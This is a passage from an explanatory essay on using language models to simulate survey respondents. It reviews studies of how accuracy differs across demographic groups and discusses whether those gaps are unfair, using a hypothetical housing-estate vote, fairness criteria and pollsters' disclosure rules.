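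The researchers then tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and 133 questions from the General Social Survey. They measured error by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the predicted answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real ones, so a perfect match scores 0. The table shows the errors of the largest model, Llama 3 70B, before and after training.

| Group | Pew, before | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
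|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.131 | 0.084 | 0.153 | 0.083 |
| Black | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.139 | 0.094 |
| Hispanic | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.115 |
| Democrat | 0.118 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 0.076 |
| Republican | 0.174 | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| College graduate | 0.125 | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.077 |
| Less than high school | 0.151 | 0.091 | 0.180 | 0.108 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.179 | 0.082 |
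| Income under $30,000 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.171 | 0.086 |

With more data about people, predictions became more accurate for every group. The accuracy gap between Republicans and Democrats fell by about three quarters on the Pew questions and almost as much on the General Social Survey. The part of the gap that disappeared can't have been due to Republicans' opinions being unpredictable.

Some gaps widened, though. On the General Social Survey, the gap between Hispanic and white respondents grew from 0.019 to 0.032, and it also grew in the three smaller models. Llama 3's error had been smaller for Black respondents than for white respondents, but it became larger.

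Sampling error explains part of the growth in the gap, because it makes up more of the total error as the model improves. Resampling the real respondents gives an error of 0.050 for the Hispanic group and 0.014 for the white group. If this sampling error is independent of the model's own error, the gap between the two groups in Llama 3's own error still grew from about 0.012 to 0.022.

Other results depend on the model. On the General Social Survey, Mistral 7B's party gap grew from 0.007 to 0.024 and its education gap from 0.005 to 0.022, even though its error fell for every group. Training on surveys doesn't always raise accuracy either. In *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, it didn't improve predictions of Chilean opinion.

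It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from correcting false ideas about groups. Before training, Llama 2 7B scored 0.173 on the Pew questions, barely better than the 0.178 that an even split between the options would score. So the model may have had trouble with the lettered format, and training could have fixed that without teaching it anything about Republicans.

But Llama 2 7B also learned something about groups. Before training, naming the right education group in the prompt didn't reliably bring the model's predictions closer to that group's real answers. After training it did, even for four education groups that were not in the training data. The model also closed 38% to 55% of the distance to the sampling floor for four age groups that were not in the training data, but only 28% for people in the "other" race category, perhaps because that label covers so many different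 people.

### A few real answers in the prompt

An easier remedy is to put examples of real answers in the prompt. Simmons and Savinov (2024), in *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They had it predict how warmly demographic groups feel towards 11 targets, such as Muslims and the Republican Party, using ratings from the American National Election Studies. In one experiment, they gave the model up to ten of a group's own average ratings and had it predict the rest. In another, they gave it complete sets of ratings from up to six other groups.

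Both kinds of example reduced the average error, but they reduced it much more for non-Hispanic white people, whose ratings the model already predicted best. Ratings from other groups barely changed the error for Black and Hispanic people. Black people's own ratings made little difference at first, and the error for Black people rose when the prompt included six or more of them.

Simmons and Savinov suspect that choosing examples at random favoured white people, who made up about three quarters of the respondents. That could explain the result of the experiment that used ratings from other groups, but not why Black people's own ratings made the predictions worse. Extra information can't lower the predictability ceiling, because a good predictor can ignore it. The increase in error must therefore come from the model, the test or chance. Chance could play a part because so few ratings were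 left to predict by then.

### Interviews and long questionnaires

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected much more information about each person. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their life story and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and other questionnaires, then repeated them two weeks later. The original study used GPT-4o, but the results below come from an update that uses Claude Opus 5.5.

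The model predicted each person's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions without being given their answer to the question it was predicting. The last column shows accuracy divided by how often people gave the same answers when asked again.

| Information about each person | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
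| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The scaled scores slightly overstate how close the model is to the predictability ceiling, but they show that demographics leave out a lot. Always guessing the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, almost as often as the demographic personas were.

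Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% with interviews and surveys but only 62.2% with demographics, so training on those answers helped little without more information about the individual. That missing information, rather than stereotypes, probably causes most of the errors that demographic personas make about individuals.

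The next table shows the accuracy gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted group for each attribute, in percentage points.

| Attribute | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

All three gaps shrank, and the reduction for ideology was statistically significant. With the added information, no gap was larger than the difference in how consistently the groups answered. This supports both sides of the dispute. Some groups do give less consistent answers than others, but the extra 4 points in the education gap with demographic personas were avoidable.

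This comparison has some limits. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest groups, so it doesn't show whether the group that the model predicted worst was also the least consistent. It can't be negative, so chance differences make it larger. Only about 24 participants had not finished high school, so the education result is weak evidence about people with the least schooling.

The results for race changed between versions. The 2024 abstract posted by the University of Washington reported that interviews reduced differences in accuracy between racial groups. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park explained that information about people's idiosyncrasies makes the models less likely to generalise from race. But in the updated results, the racial gap was 1.8 points when the models used demographics and 3.6 when they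 used interviews, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Combining interviews with survey answers had no clear effect on the gap. The effect of interviews on the racial gap may therefore depend on the model.

The racial gap widened because some groups gained more accuracy than others, not because any group lost accuracy. With demographics, the average was 60.4% and the gap was 1.8 points, so no large group could have scored above 62.2%. With interviews, the average rose to 69.4% and the gap to 3.6 points, so none could have scored below 65.8%. Every racial group in the comparison must therefore have gained at least 3.6 points. The same reasoning applies to religious attendance, where the gap grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points when the model had both interviews and survey answers. Gender gaps were always below 1 point.

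Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, although they collected the data before founding it.

### Digital twins that gained almost nothing

More information about each person doesn't always help this much. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The people and their twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, then answered the same questions in 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms and misinformation.

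Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.83. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers separate people who score high on a question from people who score low.

| Information about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
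| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with GPT-4.1's answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The additional answers helped the twins rank people but made no clear difference to accuracy. The complete twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues report these gaps only for the complete twins, so we can't tell whether the extra answers changed them. But since average accuracy barely rose, a large gain for one group would have required losses for others.

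To test whether the information or the language model limited accuracy, the researchers trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, on up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question. Even with all the information about each person, its predictions had an average correlation of less than 0.29 with the real answers. Much of the variation may therefore be unpredictable from these 500 answers by any method. The language model also limited accuracy, because XGBoost needed only about 75 participants' answers to match the twins.

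The type of information probably explains much of the disagreement with Park and colleagues. They predicted people's answers to a general survey from their other answers to the same survey and from interviews about their lives. Interviewees directly stated the answers to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten. A personality test reveals much less about how someone will react to an unfamiliar hiring algorithm. The two studies also used different models and measures of accuracy, which may explain some of the disagreement.

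More detail can also introduce errors. Columbia DAPLab, a lab involved in the digital twin research, reports that richer descriptions of people made simulated answers more progressive. This would reduce accuracy most for conservatives. But Park and colleagues found almost no political lean when Claude Opus 5.5 had both interviews and survey answers.

Verasight's experiments had similarly uneven results. In the 2025 follow-up, voting records, opinions on tariffs and a newer model improved predictions of the midterm vote but worsened predictions of Trump's approval. Morris and colleagues later tried live news and combinations of models, without success. Having the model reason step by step about the persona helped much more, cutting the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7 without new data about people.

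Morris and colleagues suggest that extra facts can make predictions less accurate because a language model, unlike a regression, hasn't learned from survey data how those facts relate to the answers. That fits *Necessary for What?*, where a regression made better use of the same facts. But Verasight didn't publish each group's error before and after these changes, so we can't tell which groups' predictions improved.

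### Partial pooling

Statisticians had a way to estimate small groups' opinions long before language models existed. Suppose a poll interviews ten rural students and eight of them support a policy, while results from other students and other rural people suggest that support should be about 50%. The ten interviews alone give an estimate of 80%, which could easily be a fluke. Partial pooling combines the two:

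estimate = n ÷ (n + k) × the group's own result + k ÷ (n + k) × the result expected from similar groups

Here, n is the number of people interviewed in the group, and k, which the method estimates from the data, is larger when groups resemble each other more. If k is 10, the estimate for the rural students is 65%. With 100 interviews and the same 80% result, the estimate would be 77%, because the method relies less on the other groups when it has more interviews from this one.

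Pollsters often use multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). It predicts each group's answers from characteristics such as age and sex, drawing partly on data from other groups, then weights the groups to match the population.

*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, November 2026) compared MRP with synthetic respondents in a contest whose methods and rule for choosing winners were preregistered. Each method estimated how many South Koreans in each of 14 sex-and-age groups used services such as YouTube, messaging apps and paid subscriptions. The true figures came from a survey of 8,675 people, and each method worked from samples of 50 to 800 of them. Gemini and EXAONE generated the synthetic respondents.

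MRP was the best of the methods that used only the sample. Its average error fell from 8.8 points with 50 people to 3.0 with 800. With 100 people, it was as accurate as simple group averages from almost 400. After Kim used the sample to correct their bias, synthetic respondents did about as well as MRP when the sample was 50 people, but worse than simple averages when it was 400. Reusing the previous year's survey, which had 9,699 respondents, gave an error of 3.7 points with no new interviews.

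Kim then left one group out of the sample and had each method estimate that group's opinions from the other groups. The table shows the average error for a sample of 50 people.

| Method | Error, in points |
|---|---|
| MRP with Gemini's synthetic answers as an extra predictor | 8.3 |
| EXAONE's synthetic answers, corrected for bias | 9.5 |
| A stronger version of MRP | 9.9 |
| MRP with EXAONE's synthetic answers as an extra predictor | 10.3 |
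| MRP | 11.1 |
| EXAONE's synthetic answers, uncorrected | 14.4 |

Corrected synthetic answers beat ordinary MRP on average here, but not consistently enough to count as a win under the preregistered rule. With 800 people, MRP's error fell to 4.6 points, while the error of the uncorrected synthetic answers stayed at 14.4. In the 40 preregistered comparisons for missing groups, the statistical methods did better in 22, synthetic respondents did better in 10, and 8 had no clear winner. All ten synthetic wins were against a simpler form of partial pooling that ignored age and sex.

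The best method with 50 people, MRP with Gemini's answers, combined both sources. It uses the sampled groups to estimate how much weight to give the synthetic answers, so they can be useful even if they are all too high. It beat ordinary MRP for missing groups at every sample size. But Kim designed it after seeing the contest's results, so it still needs testing on new data.

Synthetic respondents also did badly for teenagers because the personas included nobody under 19, so 19-year-olds had to represent everyone aged 10 to 19. Correcting the averages would not fix this. EXAONE's answers were 7 points off for real 19-year-olds but 12 for the whole age group.

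The contest covered habits instead of opinions and didn't compare groups by race, education or income, so it doesn't show whether partial pooling would narrow those gaps. It might not, because partial pooling moves a small group's estimate towards the estimates for similar groups, which is a deliberate form of between-group flattening. If 80% of rural students really support the policy, the estimate of 65% is 15 points too low, and this kind of error is largest for the groups with the most unusual opinions.

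In Kim's test, when a group was missing from a small sample, MRP's worst estimate was off by 49.5 points. The synthetic answers with the highest average error of any method had a smaller worst error, at 42.4 points.

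## Whether unequal accuracy is unfair, and to whom

Suppose a city official wants to know whether the tenants of a housing estate support a plan to demolish and rebuild it. The official has a language model answer as several hundred tenants instead of asking the tenants themselves. The simulated answers show 57% support, but true support is 42%. The official tells the council that most tenants want the plan, and the council approves it.

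The tenants and the official can both complain, but about different things. The model was wrong about the tenants, most of whom may now lose homes they wanted to keep. The official relied on the prediction and made a false statement in good faith. A tenant who uses a chatbot could have a separate complaint if the chatbot guesses from their income and address that they support the plan, and tailors its answers to that guess.

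### Which harms are documented

Researchers have documented many errors in how models describe groups, but much less of the resulting harm. *When Synthetic Users Fail* describes product teams that use synthetic respondents to choose features, marketers who use them to estimate demand, and policy analysts who use them to gauge how a population might react. Rothschild and colleagues warn that biased errors could reinforce discrimination and misdirect public resources, and they point to extensive evidence of racial bias in AI systems for health care and criminal justice. But nobody appears to have documented a decision that went against a group because a synthetic sample misrepresented its opinions. Wang and colleagues argue that misportraying a group harms it regardless of any decision that follows. That is a moral claim, which accuracy figures can't settle.

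The evidence of harm is better for people who rely on the predictions, especially researchers. Bisbee and colleagues used synthetic answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to estimate how one characteristic or opinion relates to another, and 48% of the relationships differed significantly from those in the human data (cited in Porter, 2026, *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*). Nearly a third of the relationships that differed pointed in the opposite direction, so a researcher who trusted the synthetic data would have got the direction wrong for about one relationship in seven.

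The evidence is thinnest for chatbot users. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that between 5% and 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political, and that people asked for facts much more often than for advice on how to vote. Only 8% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. These figures indicate how many people might be affected, but they don't measure how often chatbots guess users' opinions. The models in *Necessary for What?* relied heavily on demographic labels, but they were answering as the person described, not talking to that person. In the same study, demographic facts barely improved predictions of individuals' answers, so users who gave a chatbot such facts would lose some privacy for little gain in accuracy.

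### The case that the gaps are unfair

The official's report puts opposition to the plan at 43% of tenants, when 58% actually oppose it. A councillor who wants to respect the tenants' wishes will therefore vote for the plan. The error is unfair to the majority who oppose it, but not to the 42% who support it, because they get what they want.

A similar error about homeowners might do less damage, because they may have other ways to be heard, such as a residents' association or a councillor who lives nearby. Groups that officials seldom hear from have fewer chances to correct a wrong estimate. They are often also expensive to survey, so an official with a small budget might interview the homeowners and simulate the tenants. If the model is also least accurate for such groups, as Rothschild and colleagues suspect, the people with the least influence would get the worst estimates.

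Rothschild and colleagues see unequal accuracy as a breach of the principle of justice in the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics. The principle requires that the benefits and harms of research be distributed fairly. When errors fall mainly on particular groups, those groups bear more of the harm, while whoever avoided paying for interviews keeps the savings.

Some critics object to simulation even when it is accurate. If the model had estimated support at 42%, the official would have known how many tenants opposed the plan, but the tenants would have had no chance to explain why or to propose repairs instead. *MetaPersona* (2026), which presents a method for building synthetic populations, warns users not to replace engagement with affected communities with these populations when making consequential decisions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and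 Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* gives a similar warning, particularly about groups that are under-represented in training data.

This objection is about consent and participation, so better accuracy would not answer it. It becomes an objection about inequality only if the city asks some groups and simulates others. If the city simulated everyone, the objection would apply equally to tenants and homeowners.

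### The case that they need not be

A model can predict individuals less accurately in one group than in another without harming anyone. Suppose the model is wrong about 40% of tenants and 15% of homeowners, but its mistakes cancel out, so it predicts each group's level of support exactly. The official's report is then correct for both groups. The model's mistakes about which tenants support the plan could harm them only if someone used the individual predictions.

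Being hard to predict can even protect people, because a campaign or company that could guess their opinions from a few facts could target them with messages they find hard to resist. *MetaPersona* acknowledges that realistic synthetic audiences could help people optimize persuasive messages, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* warns that someone could test manipulative messages on such audiences at scale. Closing an accuracy gap by collecting two-hour interviews from the less predictable group would weaken its members' protection. However, privacy only justifies errors about individuals, since overstating the tenants' support by 15 points doesn't conceal any tenant's opinion.

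Making a prediction is also separate from deciding how to use it. The official chose to present 57% as a fact, and the council chose to act on it. If the official had known that the model is typically off by about 15 points for groups like this one, they would have seen that true support could as easily be 42% as 72%. That would have been enough to keep them from claiming a majority, even without knowing which way the model errs.

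Correcting the estimate is harder than distrusting it, because the official would need to know that the model overestimates tenants' support on this kind of question, and Ratto found that the direction of models' errors varies by topic. Asking tenants directly would be safer. If the official interviewed 100 randomly chosen tenants and all of them answered, the sample would show a false majority for the plan only about 4% of the time.

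This defense works for users who know about the error and have the means to check it. It doesn't help the tenants, who may never learn that a model answered for them. Chatbot users are in a similar position if the chatbot doesn't tell them what it guessed about their views. They can correct the guess if the chatbot says "you probably support this", but not if it silently leaves out the arguments against it.

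### Equal accuracy as a standard

The simplest definition of fairness here requires the same individual accuracy for every group. Berk and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, call this overall accuracy equality. They note that people seldom use it because it counts all kinds of mistakes equally. In criminal justice, that means treating releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime as no worse than detaining someone who would not have.

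Because of the same weakness, a model that predicts opinions can pass the test and still predict a majority that doesn't exist. Suppose the estate has 1,000 tenants and the surrounding streets have 1,000 homeowners, and 420 people in each group support the plan.

| | Tenants | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents whom the model counts as supporters | 150 | 75 |
| Supporters whom the model counts as opponents | 0 | 75 |
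| Individual accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Predicted support | 57% | 42% |
| Actual support | 42% | 42% |

Overall accuracy is equal for homeowners and tenants, but the model gets homeowners' level of support exactly right and is wrong about which side most tenants are on. The equal-accuracy standard ignores the direction of errors, which determines whether they cancel out.

A developer can also meet the standard of equal accuracy by making a model worse. If accuracy is 85% for homeowners and 70% for tenants, replacing about 43% of the homeowners' predictions with coin tosses would bring both groups to 70% without benefiting the tenants. If 70% is the best any predictor could do for tenants with the available information, making the homeowners' predictions worse is the only way to equalize accuracy.

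When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 3 on survey data, it predicted the General Social Survey answers of both Hispanic and white respondents more accurately, but the gap in accuracy between the two groups grew. The trained model is therefore less fair by a standard of equal error.

Equal accuracy doesn't settle whether errors are fair, as a dispute about criminal justice software shows. Many American courts use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate. But it wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often, while it more often mislabeled white defendants as low risk (*Algorithmic Fairness*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues that most prominent definitions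 of fairness equalize some form of accuracy, and that equal accuracy is not enough for equal justice.

Researchers have proved that when an outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect predictor generally can't have the same rates of both kinds of error in each group and also make a given prediction equally likely to be right in each. Suppose 42% of tenants and 60% of homeowners support a plan, and a model correctly identifies 80% of supporters and 80% of opponents in each group. Its predictions of support will be right 74% of the time for tenants and 86% for homeowners. Opinions usually differ between groups, so almost any comparison of synthetic respondents involves this conflict.

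The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that, of the proposed statistical measures, fairness requires only calibration within groups, so that a score means the same thing whoever receives it. If a model gives a set of tenants a 57% chance of supporting the plan, 57% of them should support it, and the same should hold for homeowners. For synthetic samples, calibration seems a better standard than equal accuracy. It would rule out the official's false majority, because a calibrated model's average prediction for a group matches the group's real support. But it would allow a model to identify individual supporters much better in one group than in the other.

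Calibration is hard to achieve because everyone belongs to many groups. Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for Black and white people, and for men and women, will not be calibrated for every other group those people belong to unless the predictions are perfect. The climate study found this kind of problem, with models overstating Black women's concern relative to Black men's while understating women's concern overall.

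### Avoidable error

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that a model is unjust if its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups could be improved without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. By this standard, if a new prompt would raise accuracy for tenants from 70% to 76% and lower it for homeowners from 85% to 84%, a researcher who kept the old prompt would be treating tenants unjustly. Replacing the predictions for homeowners with coin tosses would not remove the injustice, because the model would still make avoidable errors about tenants.

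Lazar and Stone also hold that poor performance is less unjust when it has an innocent statistical cause, and more unjust when it comes from training on the results of past injustice. They also consider the power of whoever endorses the model, so a government has more to answer for than an individual who makes the same prediction.

They think that a prediction can be unjust apart from any decision based on it, because societies already measure and represent privileged people better than others, and endorsing another model that does the same helps sustain the inequality. This contradicts the defense that a prediction is not a decision. The argument is most persuasive for published estimates, which shape how people see a group even if no official acts on them. It is less persuasive for a draft questionnaire that a researcher tries on synthetic respondents and then throws away.

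The principle applies naturally to poor people and racial minorities, but less clearly to Republicans and conservatives, whose opinions models predicted less accurately in several tests. They are not systematically disadvantaged in the way Lazar and Stone have in mind, yet they could reasonably object if a newspaper published false estimates of their opinions. The principle also needs a limit on what counts as avoidable, since interviewing enough people could prevent almost any error. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two crime-prediction algorithms that both distribute harm unevenly, and argues that no prevailing theory, including predictive justice, fully explains why the two seem morally different.

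### Judging the error by the decision

A 15-point error matters when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold for a decision. If true support among tenants is 42% and the model predicts 57%, the error would change a decision that requires a simple majority, but not one that requires a two-thirds majority. If true support were 72% and the model predicted 87%, the official's claim about a majority would still be true.

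The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Wrongly reporting that tenants support demolition could destroy homes, while wrongly reporting that they oppose it might only delay the work. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) treats the relative weight given to each kind of error as a policy choice for the people with a stake in the outcome, and says the weights should be the same for every group. In the official's case, the council and tenants could agree in advance that the plan needs clear evidence of support. An estimate of 57% with a typical error of 15 points would then not be enough, whether it described tenants or homeowners.

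This standard fits synthetic respondents well because it connects accuracy to what people do with the answers. Its weakness is that a model's developer rarely knows what decisions the model will inform. Lazar and Stone add that people who judge a prediction by the decisions it will lead to can't also use it to justify those decisions without arguing in a circle. They suggest testing a model across a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to decide.

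### Synthetic voters in campaigns

Novelli's guidelines for political parties, which he discussed with Karpas in August 2026, are a practical way to judge errors by the decision they affect. The guidelines rule out using simulated focus groups to learn how people make sense of politics. Under them, whether a party should test a message or position on synthetic voters depends on how risky the decision is and how closely those voters resemble real ones. Novelli is particularly worried about outliers, because he thinks models imitate average behavior well but miss the unusual people who change others' minds.

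Porter, writing in a trade magazine for campaign professionals, thinks plausible answers from a model are more dangerous than absurd ones. A campaign manager who asks a model what undecided voters thought of a debate will get a convincing reply within minutes, but it won't have come from any voter.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes predicting an election from measuring what the public thinks, both of which campaigns might want. Experts already predict elections from the president's approval rating and economic growth, without having to talk to voters, but Recht doubts that simulated people can measure public opinion. On this view, a synthetic sample that predicted an election perfectly might still be a poor guide to what voters want.

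The midterms were an unusually good test of prediction because the models could not have seen the results in training. Five weeks before the election, Morris, Leff and Enns had GPT-6-sol estimate how 1,000 synthetic voters in each of 14 states would vote. Their report for Verasight, *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, compares these estimates with polling averages from the same date and with preliminary returns.

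| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. The synthetic voters did slightly worse on every measure, but 14 races are too few to show that they always would. Verasight also sells surveys of real people.

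The errors were largest for young voters, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. Campaigns often want to persuade or mobilize these people, so the synthetic voters were least reliable for the groups a campaign might most want help with. If the errors led a campaign to give up on young non-voters, it might not visit them or address their concerns, which could give them even less reason to vote. This harm is plausible, but Verasight did not test what campaigns did with the predictions.

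Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas about a wider risk. Political leaders help shape what the public thinks about. If they learn the public's opinions from AI and repeat them back, an artificial picture of those opinions could become part of political reality. The official's false majority could have this effect if tenants who opposed the plan heard that most of their neighbors wanted it and stopped objecting.

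Campaigns can also use AI to reach real voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters than before, and sometimes to persuade them. A poor model could still misinterpret the replies, but voters would at least have a chance to give their own opinions.

### What the pollsters' association requires

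The American Association for Public Opinion Research does not ban synthetic respondents, but its members tightened its ethics code in June 2026, a month after the task force led by Rothschild and Marlar published its report. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to label AI-generated cases and forbids them to call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They must also explain how they generated the answers, state how many humans responded, and describe any human checks on the AI's output.

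The task force regards generating synthetic responses as the riskiest of the core survey tasks it considered. It advises researchers who use synthetic respondents in place of people to survey at least some real people too, compare the two sets of answers, and use the human answers to correct the synthetic estimates. Ideally, they would confirm that the answers match well enough before generating more synthetic ones. On new topics, older surveys may be out of date, so researchers may need to survey people at the same time.

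If the official had followed these rules, the report would have said that no tenants had answered, and a councillor might have asked for interviews. But the code doesn't require researchers to publish the error for each group. A company could check its synthetic sample against a national survey, find a small overall error and disclose that check without revealing that its estimates for Black or low-income respondents were much worse. The task force asks for known biases only in its "enhanced" disclosures, which it encourages but doesn't require.

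The code also does little to protect people whom a model imitates without their knowledge. It defines participants as human beings whose attitudes or other characteristics researchers measure, so its rules on consent and privacy cover someone who supplies answers for a digital twin but not a tenant whom the official merely simulated. The code's duties to the public, such as correcting published errors, still apply, but AAPOR can't enforce them against an official or a campaign that isn't a member.

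### Whether the cause of a gap matters

Support was 42%, and the council's decision was equally mistaken whether the false estimate came from a stereotype of tenants that the model had learned or from a prompt that pushed the model towards the first option. The cause matters more when deciding who is to blame and who should fix the problem.

The tenants' strongest complaint is about model bias. If a model predicts their opinions wrongly because it learned about them mainly from other people's writing, the error is avoidable and repeats a disadvantage they already have. The developer is in the best position to correct it, but an official who knew about the bias and used the model anyway would share the blame.

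Differences in predictability usually weaken the complaint of unfairness, since no developer can remove real randomness from people's answers. But the complaint can still hold if a group is hard to predict because of the facts researchers chose to put in a persona. Party reveals little about how Black Americans differ from each other, for example, so a researcher who describes everyone by party and ideology has chosen information that works better for some groups than for others. Survey questions can have the same effect. If their wording is clear to graduates but confusing to people who left school early, the people who left early would look unpredictable because the questions weren't designed for them.

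Whether an accuracy gap is unfair can depend on its cause. If a known change to the prompt would remove the gap, a researcher who doesn't make that change is careless, and a group that suffers as a result has a good complaint against the researcher. If the gap comes only from sampling error in the benchmark survey, the model's predictions for the group may be correct. In that case the predictions aren't unfair to the group, though its members might still ask why the survey interviewed so few of them.
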